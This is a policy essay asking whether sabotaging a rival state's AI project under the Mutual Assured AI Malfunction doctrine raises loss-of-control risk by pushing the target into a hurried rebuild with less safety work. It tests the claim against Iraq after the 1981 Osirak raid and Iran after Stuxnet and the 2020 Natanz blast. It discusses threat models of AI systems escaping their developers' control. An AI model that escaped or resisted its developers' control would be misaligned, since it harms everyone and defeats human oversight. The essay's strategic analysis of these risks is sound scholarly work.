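# Rebuilding After Sabotage and Its Effect on AI Safety

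## The claim that sabotage makes a rival's AI more dangerous

Sabotage of an AI project is a cyber or physical attack, covert or open, by a state seeking to delay or disable a rival's work. It became a regular subject of strategic writing in 2025, because some strategists expect very advanced AI to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. One objection is that sabotage could make the rival's AI less safe. Suppose an attack delays a state's AI project by a year. The state still wants the system and has a new reason to fear its enemies, so it makes up the year by skipping testing, human oversight, and alignment work, which is the research and training meant to make an AI system act as its developers intend. The attacker then faces the rival's system on the original date, but with less safety work done on it.

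The most important accident here is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count it as the one danger absent from earlier arms races, which could end in defeat or war. An uncontrolled system could harm the attacker as badly as the state that built it.

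There is no public record of a state losing a year on a major AI project to an attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, but a strike on a company's cloud sites reveals little about how a state would rebuild a project it thought vital to its survival. The argument therefore rests on other evidence, much of it from attacks on nuclear programmes.

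### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for sabotage as policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They argue that a state that tries to dominate the others by building it alone should expect them to sabotage the project first.

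In principle, any capable power could threaten to sabotage another's AI. Most commentators picture the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), notes that these roles could be reversed, and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The attacks range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically destroying data centres, with the harsher measures held in reserve.

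The proposal responds to two fears. A rival that keeps control of a superintelligence might use it to invent new weapons, undo other states' nuclear deterrents and dictate terms to them. A rival that loses control of one endangers everyone, including its allies. Both fears are greatest during what Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for other states to notice and act.

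The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack in kind. Under MAIM, one side would attack a rival's AI project before it was finished, rather than retaliate for an earlier attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that such threats are neither credible nor stabilising. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangers their critics describe come from the race to superintelligence itself.

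The accident objection matters more to an attacker who fears loss of control than to one who fears only domination. A hurried rebuild could cause the accident the attack was supposed to prevent, so delaying the rival by a year is not enough to make the attack a success. If the attacker fears only domination, it may count that delay as a success even if the rival cuts its testing short.

### Four links

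The objection sounds like a single claim, but it joins four, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The target rebuilds.
2. It rebuilds faster, or aims higher, than before the attack.
3. It takes the time out of its safety margin, which is the testing, oversight, alignment work and time that a developer spends beyond the least needed to finish a working system.
4. Total accident risk rises as a result.

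Rebuilding is plausible but not certain. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney observe that a state can replace destroyed data centres and move training to other facilities. It might also go underground or spread the work over many smaller sites. But Delaney also notes that compute is now concentrated and depends on specialised chips, data centres and power, and that hardening would take time and money. He gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States, facing such attacks, would back down rather than risk a world war, in which case it would not be trying to make up lost time.

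A state that rebuilds after sabotage may still be vulnerable to attack. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side strengthens its defences and uses up its available methods. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone.

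How much lost time a state can recover by cutting safety work depends partly on how much it had planned. Suppose a project needs 30 months of essential work and has set aside another 6 months for safety. An attack adds 12 months. If the state drops every safety measure, it recovers 6 of the 12. It must make up the other 6 with more money, more chips or longer hours, or finish late. A state can therefore recover a full year by skipping safety work only if it had planned at least a year of it. Careless developers have little safety work to cut, so the objection is strongest against attacks on careful developers, whose projects least deserve to be attacked.

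Accident risk can fall even when sabotage shrinks the safety margin, because some projects never recover. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of finishing and, if it finishes, a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic accident. The overall risk is 9 percent. An attack cuts the chance of finishing to 60 percent, and haste raises the chance of an accident to 14 percent. The overall risk falls to 8.4 percent, although the project is more dangerous if it finishes. If the attack had left a 70 percent chance of finishing, the overall risk would have risen to 9.8 percent. These numbers are made up too, but they show that a small change in the chance of finishing can reverse the result.

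Delay may also be useful in itself. Delaney counts the extra time for solving alignment among the main benefits of a successful MAIM standoff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race would speed them up. Barnett and Scher, who would prefer an international halt, still rate loss of control as a medium risk in a world of mutual sabotage threats and a high risk in a race run by the US government. But they are all thinking mainly of states that hold back under threat, while the accident objection is about a state that has already lost a data centre and decided to press on.

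### What "faster" can mean

Arguments about rebuilding go wrong most easily over the word "faster", which has three meanings.

It can mean a higher rate of work. After an attack, a government may double the budget, hire more engineers and install machines more quickly than ever, but we can't infer from this when it will finish.

It can mean that the project finishes earlier than it would have without the attack, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose a project is 36 months from its goal at its present pace, and an attack destroys 12 months of work, leaving 48 months of work to do. If the state works a quarter faster, it needs 38.4 months and still finishes more than two months late. To finish on the original date, it must work a third faster until the end. In general, it must multiply its pace by 1 + D/R, where D is the work destroyed and R is the work that remained before the attack, both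 in months at the old pace. The required speed-up is therefore greater when the project is closer to its goal. The same attack on a project 12 months from its goal would force the state to double its pace.

Sabotage may also lead a rival to seek a more advanced end point. A state that wanted only the option of building a bomb may decide after an attack that it wants the bomb itself, as many writers have argued of Iraq after 1981. An AI project might similarly move from building tools that help researchers to pursuing a full intelligence recursion. Even if that project finished later than planned, it could leave the attacker worse off.

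None of these establishes whether a rebuild reduced safety. A project can finish a year late and still have skipped half its safety tests. A surge in spending, the usual sign of a determined rebuild, could even protect the safety margin, because a government that spends more to make up lost time has less need to cut safety work.

### Nuclear terms, and why 60 percent is close to 90

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, which spin fast enough to push the heavier molecules outward. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants link them in groups called cascades. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to below 5 percent. Above 20 percent, uranium is considered highly enriched,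 and about 90 percent is weapons grade. The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds. By its count Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on the eve of the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, worked out what that stock represented in separative work, the standard measure of the effort a plant puts into enrichment. Its unit is the SWU. The calculation first gives uranium of each grade a value per kilogram, where x is the share of uranium-235:

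V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work in a step is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms. The total uranium must balance (F = P + W), and so must the uranium-235, so the grades and any one mass determine the other two. Goldston's figures come out exactly if natural uranium is 0.71 percent uranium-235, the plant discards waste at 0.3 percent while enriching to 60 percent, and it leaves the waste at 20 percent in the last step.

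| Step | Feed | Product | Waste | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 60 percent | 64,200 kg at 0.71 percent | 440.9 kg | 63,760 kg at 0.3 percent | 55,330 SWU |
| 60 percent to 90 percent | 440.9 kg at 60 percent | 252 kg | 189 kg at 20 percent | 564 SWU |

The last step takes 1 percent of the total work. That share depends somewhat on the waste assumption. A plant that stripped the final waste down to 0.3 percent would need about 1,330 SWU and produce 293 kilograms, but this would still be less than 3 percent of the work. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives a looser figure, with over 90 percent of the work complete once uranium reaches 60 percent enrichment.

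Counting atoms makes the reason easier to see. About 7 of every thousand atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant that lost no uranium-235 would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent, and about 4 more to reach 90 percent.

Goldston estimates that a cascade of 175 IR-6 machines, one of Iran's more productive types, does 912 separative work units (SWU) a year. One cascade would need about sixty years to make the 60 percent stock from natural uranium, but only about seven and a half months to enrich all of it to 90 percent. That would be enough for nine weapons, or one every 25 days, using the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon.

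The final step isn't strictly necessary either. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, says that uranium enriched to 60 percent suffices for a fairly compact explosive, and Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, makes the same point about the stock Iran held when the bombing began. A state would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working device, so none of these figures shows how long it would take to make a bomb.

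The calculation shows that the setback from sabotage depends on what survives. A state that loses nearly all its centrifuges but keeps its 60 percent uranium does not need to repeat the enrichment it has already done, and a small hidden plant could do the rest. Estimating the delay from the number of wrecked machines would badly overstate it.

### Where the nuclear analogy is weakest

Nuclear programmes are the natural place to look for evidence because states have repeatedly attacked them to slow them down, and inspectors have recorded some of what followed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear work. Barnett and Scher add the Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime project and American cyber operations against North Korea.

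Still, a record of strong states attacking weaker ones may be a poor guide to what an equal would do. Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, though they accept that leaders might risk it if the alternative were lasting inferiority.

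The target also differs. Enriched uranium keeps its value, and inspectors can weigh it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights store the results of a long training run, much as the 60 percent stock stores years of centrifuge time. Bombs are less likely to destroy weights because a developer can copy them to another site, which is impossible with uranium. But weights lose value as the field advances, and a year-old model may be no help against a rival that kept working. AI progress is also harder to measure. No inspectorate measures AI capability as precisely as inspectors weigh uranium, and Rendall and colleagues call existing assessments imprecise and often wrong.

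Nuclear weapons and AI differ most on safety. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear weapons are inert and very hard to set off without a human decision. A government that rushed a bomb programme endangered its own workers and neighbours first, but the bomb could not pursue aims of its own. Attacks on nuclear sites can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether and how fast states rebuild, but very little about whether a hurried AI developer would drop the tests that keep its system under control. Evidence on that question has to come from formal models of races, secret weapons projects and the way AI developers behave under pressure.

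## How an attack can create a more determined programme: Iraq after 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. The attack lasted less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, according to the National Security Archive's history of the raid, which Shafaq News carried in *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), by CIA analysts, records that the bombs destroyed the containment vessel and control room before the reactor had run. Iraq still had a smaller French reactor at the same site and about 12 kilograms of French uranium fuel enriched to 93 percent. Iraqi engineers later planned to salvage Osirak's surviving pumps, generators and heat exchangers.

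Confidence that a quick strike can stop a weapons programme rests largely on this one raid, as the political scientist Dan Reiter observed in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Its defenders say it kept Saddam Hussein from having the bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, but critics say it led him to pursue the secret bomb programme that Israel was trying to prevent.

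### What the reactor could have produced

Iraq had wanted a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France sold it a light-water research reactor instead. Such a reactor makes plutonium slowly because it has few spare neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. The rate was disputed, and Reiter collects the competing estimates. The last column below divides 5 kilograms, the amount he gives for the most compact bomb design, by each estimate to give the time needed to make enough plutonium for one bomb. These are minimum times because Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb with so little plutonium.

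| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

These estimates all assume that nobody interfered. To make the plutonium, Iraqi staff would have had to put extra uranium in or around the reactor core, let it absorb neutrons, and remove it for chemical separation. Reiter reports that a single bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there continuously and filed daily reports, under an agreement that ran until 1989. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks. The reactor would also have used up its fuel faster than research required,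 and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

France had taken other precautions. It told American officials about secret technical measures, including irradiating the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle. It had also developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7 percent and useless as bomb material, and was trying to persuade Iraq to accept it.

The inspections had gaps, but Osirak was still a poor place to make a bomb in secret. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress that the inspection arrangements would fail. But some French technicians stayed on during those months, and the IAEA accounted for all the fuel afterwards.

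Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists after 2003, concludes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq wanted the Osirak reactor for the know-how. Its scientists would learn on this French reactor how to run a larger one that nobody inspected. On this view, Israel was right to worry about Iraq's intentions but wrong about how soon the reactor would matter.

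### From drift to a secret programme

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons well before the raid. In 1975 he publicly called the French purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and between 1978 and 1981 he told aides in private that Iraq needed the bomb to confront Israel. Yet he had done little to get one. His government had jailed a leading nuclear scientist, and then jailed another, Jafar Dhia Jafar, for complaining about the arrest. The war with Iran, which began in September 1980, was draining the treasury. Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, quotes Braut-Hegghammer calling the effort at this time "both directionless and disorganized". Braut-Hegghammer also wrote, in an article excerpted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome to Justify Pre-emptive Strike Against Iran's nuclear programme*, that before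 June 1981 Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons.

Within three months of the raid, Saddam had brought Jafar back. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with", and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. By the end of the year, the leadership had decided to enrich uranium and had put Jafar in charge of a new office to do it. David Albright, who took part in the later inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that Jafar told inspectors the attack had been a good catalyst and that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without it.

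According to the most quoted figures, Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter takes these figures from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist who defected, and warns that Hamza's reliability is disputed. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the programme's last chief, called Hamza a professional liar. The staff figure has some independent support. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, counted no more than several hundred people in the enrichment office in 1982 and several thousand in the whole programme by early 1991. The money is less certain, because it is unclear whether the two sums are annual or cumulative, and Albright says only that the enrichment work, the largest part of the programme, cost "more than $1 billion".

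The programme also grew late. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq studied various enrichment methods through most of the war with Iran and took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only near its end. Iraq signed the contract for its first production plant in 1987, began building a weapons design centre in 1988, and told inspectors that it had not formally decided to make bombs until 1988. So Iraq made a decision and set up a small, well-protected office soon after the raid, but its industrial effort began only six or seven years later. By then Iraq had other reasons to want the bomb, including eight years of war with a larger neighbour, and the end of that war freed money and engineers.

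### The slower route

Iraq first tried to replace the reactor. Saudi Arabia offered to help pay, but France would supply only Caramel fuel and eventually declined to rebuild it. Iraq then asked firms in several countries about an underground reactor and learned that it would be very expensive and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find it. In 1985 Iraq began designing its own plutonium reactor, Project 182, partly around parts salvaged from Osirak. It dropped the project in 1988, while still at the design stage, because it lacked heavy water and the enrichment teams needed the same workshops and engineers.

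Uranium was the remaining route, and the scientists chose to enrich it by electromagnetic separation, which American engineers had used for the Hiroshima bomb. A machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The process is slow and expensive, but the open literature described it, and Iraqi engineers could build much of the equipment at home and buy the rest without triggering export controls. They thought centrifuges were too difficult in 1981 and didn't start work on them until 1987. Progress was slow until German engineers began supplying European designs in 1988.

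When the Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991, Iraq had one centrifuge running on a test stand and a separation plant at least a year behind schedule. IAEA reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* put Iraq's total output at no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. Estimates of how much longer it needed vary. In *Iraq's Nuclear Achievements*, Zimmerman (1993) estimated that Iraq was between six months and two years from having enough uninspected material for a bomb. Jafar had expected enough by 1993 or 1994. Albright projected 1995, with material for almost twenty bombs by the end of the century if everything went well. The head of the centrifuge programme was less optimistic, and told Albright that a plant of 1,000 machines was unlikely before 1997 or 1998.

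Iraq's greater achievement was hiding the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors would keep visiting the ruins of Osirak and reporting that nothing was happening there. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair. Iraq's own intelligence service was also involved in the programme. In 1991 the American-led coalition did not know about the main centrifuge site, at Rashdiya, and so never bombed it. Many French staff had been at the Osirak reactor and could see what Iraq was doing there. After Israel destroyed it, the outside world saw far less of Iraq's work for the next nine years.

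### Would Iraq have had the bomb sooner without the raid?

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite the programme's inefficiency, Iraq was on what she calls the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Reiter had reached a similar view from older evidence, though he is less willing to credit the raid with any delay because he thinks Osirak would never have produced a bomb.

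Others think the raid delayed Iraq's programme considerably. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Ford (2004), a US Air Force major, estimates at least five to ten years in the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, but accepts that the raid may also have strengthened Iraq's desire for the bomb. Reiter sets out, in order to rebut it, Tamsett's more specific argument that the raid pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, which Iraq could not master.

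These claims all depend on what Iraq would have done with its reactor if Israel had not attacked it. If Iraq had tried to make plutonium in the 1980s, the French would very probably have noticed and cut off the fuel. A determined Saddam might then have started a secret programme anyway. Reiter concedes this, but thinks that programme would have started later than the real one did.

Iraq could have waited for the French agreement to lapse in 1989, and Saddam did decide in August 1990 to break his promises to the inspectors. Had he begun making plutonium at Osirak then, he would have had five months before the bombing began. At Israel's estimate of 8 kilograms a year, he would have made about 3.3 kilograms, still too little for a bomb. Starting a year before the war would have given him enough by the Israeli estimate, but not by the French or Iraqi ones. A working Osirak might also have left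 Iraq with more highly enriched French fuel to seize, unless France had switched the reactor to Caramel by then. The raid may therefore have removed a real danger, but that danger was nine years away and depended on a war nobody foresaw.

Reiter adds that Iraq could not have built a weapon by 1991 even with plenty of plutonium, because its scientists had not yet mastered the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core or the device that starts the chain reaction. Without the raid, a smaller programme would hardly have solved these problems sooner. But Albright reports that Iraq timed its 1988 decision to build weapons to the date when it expected to have enriched uranium. If plutonium had been on the way in 1984, Saddam would presumably have started the design work earlier, which weakens this argument.

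Without the raid, Iraq's nuclear programme would perhaps most likely have gone on drifting, at least during the war with Iran. Braut-Hegghammer's argument depends on this, and the testimony supports it, with some reservations. Iraqi scientists had been evaluating enrichment before the raid, and Hamza dates the plans for a secret reactor to the late 1970s. Jafar and his colleagues also had a motive for presenting their bomb as a response to Israel, since Iraq always denied that it had meant to misuse Osirak. However, Saddam was keeping Jafar, his best nuclear physicist, in prison before the raid, so he was not in a hurry, and he had Jafar back at work within three months of it.

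American analysts already doubted the raid's long-term benefit in the early 1980s. In a 1983 assessment, the CIA called it a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The State Department warned in an intelligence report that the attack might have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

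Iraq's invasion of Kuwait finally stopped its nuclear programme. Without the invasion, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. Defenders of the raid can fairly answer that delay is valuable because it allows time for events like this. But Israel could not have planned on such an event, and by 1990 it needed to attack again, at sites it didn't know about.

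Iraq is good evidence that an attacked state will rebuild, if switching to a different technical route counts as rebuilding, and even better evidence that it may aim higher than before. The pace of work also rose, though mostly after 1987 and for several reasons. Because Iraq never finished, it is impossible to establish whether the attack would have led it to finish sooner than if Israel had left it alone. The slow start with electromagnetic separation makes the stronger versions of that claim hard to believe.

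Iraq is only one case, so political scientists have also compared attacks statistically. Braut-Hegghammer does not expect every target to behave like Iraq. Her policy brief suggests that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process can quickly replace what it lost and has powerful people at home who want it to. Iraq fell between the two. A leading AI developer would be closer to the second kind of state, because its engineers already know how to build what the attack destroyed.

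### The crash effort of 1990

None of this bears on whether a state in a hurry will cut its safety margin. The last months of the programme provide better evidence on that question, when Iraq was hurrying because of the approaching war rather than Israel's attack nine years earlier.

In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Kamel ordered a finished nuclear explosive within six months. Iraq's enrichment plants were years from producing the uranium, so the scientists were to take it from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. Albright puts the stock at 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 175 fuel elements. About 12 kilograms were the French uranium, enriched to 93 percent, and the rest was Russian-supplied uranium initially enriched to 80 percent. One team would dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium, a second would turn it into metal, and a third would enrich the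 Russian material further in a cascade of about 50 centrifuges.

The plan put nearly everything else Iraq had built at risk. Inspectors had records of every fuel element, so their next full check would have exposed the theft and ended the pretence that had protected the programme since 1981. Kamel's managers also moved engineers from the electromagnetic plant to work on the fuel, which slowed the installation of the machines meant to supply later bombs. In return, Iraq would probably have got one weapon that was too heavy for its missiles.

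The schedule was unrealistic anyway. Only about 20 of the 50 centrifuge rotors in stock were good enough to use, and the trade embargo kept out replacements. By December the plan was to start feeding uranium into the cascade in July 1991, months after the bomb was due. According to Hamza, the designers began calculating whether they could use uranium enriched to less than 90 percent. Inspectors later judged that Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining design problems. When the bombing began on 17 January, the extraction line was ready to run, but workers had only cut the ends off a single fuel element. Even then, towards the end of the war, the leadership ordered plans for moving the work to another site. IAEA inspectors unknowingly stopped this when they arrived in May.

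The engineers still took precautions against accidents. They put the extraction line in a French-built laboratory with thick shielding and good ventilation, and first ran a test without radioactive material. They planned to process the fresh and lightly used fuel first and the most radioactive fuel elements last. The metal team planned to cast uranium in buttons of about 250 grams, partly to reduce the risk of an accidental chain reaction, although such small batches wasted uranium that Iraq could hardly spare.

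Iraq's government was willing to break a treaty and strip its own long-term programme to meet a deadline, but it still let its engineers work carefully with the only bomb material it had. They had good reason to, because an accident at Tuwaitha would have killed them and contaminated or destroyed that material.

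## How Iran responded to covert sabotage, 2010 to 2021

Braut-Hegghammer expects a state that has mastered the whole nuclear process to replace quickly whatever an attack destroys. Iran is a good test of this because its engineers could already build centrifuges and enrich uranium with them when the sabotage began, which Iraq's could not do in 1981. IAEA inspectors also counted Iran's centrifuges and measured its uranium every few months, so analysts can compare its output before and after an attack. Most of the disagreement is about what Iran would have done without the attacks, which analysts can't observe.

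The main target was Natanz, Iran's principal enrichment site, which has thousands of centrifuges in underground halls and a small pilot plant above ground. A second enrichment plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that took over the controllers running centrifuge motors. The United States created it with Israel's help, according to *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets* by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how the better-understood version of the attack worked. The IR-1, Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, is designed to spin 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up to 1,410 for 15 minutes, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotor flies apart. About 27 days later, it commanded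 them to slow almost to a halt for 50 minutes and then return to normal speed. The cycle began again after another 27 days. The software also switched off the alarms that would have warned the operators.

In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz. The journalist Kim Zetter (2011) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months, compared with about 800 in a normal year. In February 2010 inspectors reported that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant, or 1,804 machines. Six cascades there were still idle in August.

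Yet the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly that same winter and stayed up for months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, concludes that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. She adds that it may have benefited Iran overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found that the plant's performance improved from year to year, although it might have improved faster without the malware. The Daily Dot quotes her view that the attack made Iran more cautious about protecting its sites. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms.

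Barzashka's finding is compatible with the higher damage estimates, because Iran could lose many centrifuges and still produce more enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues suggest that operators may have rushed to replace broken centrifuges in cascades that were still enriching. They also note that Iran had to feed in more uranium for each kilogram of enriched uranium it produced, and that output remained far below what the machines could have achieved.

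Output figures also don't measure the use of spare parts. A later study by the Institute for Science and International Security, which Iran Times reported, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. About 9,000 were installed and 1,000 had broken in routine use, which left materials for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing another 1,000 would have used up a fifth to a half of this reserve.

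Iran replaced the broken machines and carried on. At first it may not have known they had been sabotaged, because IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway. Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran learned that the plant might be under cyberattack, and Iranian officials first publicly acknowledged a cyberattack in November 2010. Unlike an explosion, this kind of sabotage can be mistaken for the victim's own bad engineering, in which case it cannot provoke the victim. The same would be true if an AI developer mistook tampering for an ordinary failed training run.

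### The assembly hall and Pickaxe Mountain

In a 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and run no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. About a year later, Iran began to break the limits one at a time, starting with its uranium stock in July 2019 and advanced centrifuges that September. The Iran Primer's *Iran Breaches Key Limit on Uranium Enrichment* describes these steps as calibrated to press European governments to offset the sanctions. By November 2020, Iran had 12 times the permitted stock. Its breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, had fallen from a year to about three months.

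On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage. Takeyh's *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?* reports estimates that the explosion would delay deployment of thousands of these machines by up to two years. Within days Iran admitted that production would slow and promised a bigger building with more advanced equipment, according to DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire* (2020). On 8 September the head of its Atomic Energy Organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said work had begun on a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", as Radio Farda reported. By December satellite images showed new tunnel entrances, according to Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show*.

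The site known as Pickaxe Mountain, 2 kilometres south of Natanz, began this way. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that its halls are deeper than Fordow's and might have room for a small enrichment plant as well as the assembly hall. But digging took a long time, and CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) shows that builders were still at work there in mid-2026.

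In the meantime, Iran opened a temporary workshop at Natanz in April 2021. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, estimate that it could assemble a few hundred, perhaps several hundred, centrifuges a year, compared with several thousand at the destroyed hall. They link this reduced capacity to long delays in installing advanced centrifuges. An Iranian law required 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by the end of 2021, but Iran had installed only about 545 by late May 2022.

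Iran appears to have kept its quality checks at the workshop despite being in a hurry. In an official Iranian video, Albright and Burkhard identified equipment for straightening and balancing rotors and pits for test-running finished machines. They also thought Iran was much more careful about cleanliness than it had been between 2003 and 2006. Iran made the film for publicity, and the workers lack the protective clothing that staff wore in the old hall, so it may not show normal practice. Still, Iran had a practical reason to keep testing, because a badly balanced rotor breaks and skipping the tests would have wasted more time than it saved. AI developers do not have the same incentive to keep a safety test if a model works well enough to use without it.

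### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and the December law

On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a deputy defence minister whom many governments suspected of having led Iran's former nuclear weapons project. Unnamed American officials told *The New York Times* that Israel was responsible. The killing disabled no centrifuges, and American intelligence agencies had judged that year that Iran was not doing the main work of designing a bomb, so it is hard to identify a milestone that his death delayed.

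The political response was quick. By 2 December, parliament and the Guardian Council, which vets legislation, had approved a law to expand enrichment. The National Iranian American Council's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives the text. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had to immediately start producing at least 120 kilograms per year of uranium enriched to 20 percent. It had three months to start running at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, an advanced type, and a year to reach 1,000 IR-6s. After two months, the government had to stop all inspections beyond the legal minimum unless the other parties to the nuclear deal restored Iran's banking and oil trade. The law also required the agency to follow civil-defence standards when choosing sites for the new machines, and set criminal penalties for officials who refused to carry it out.

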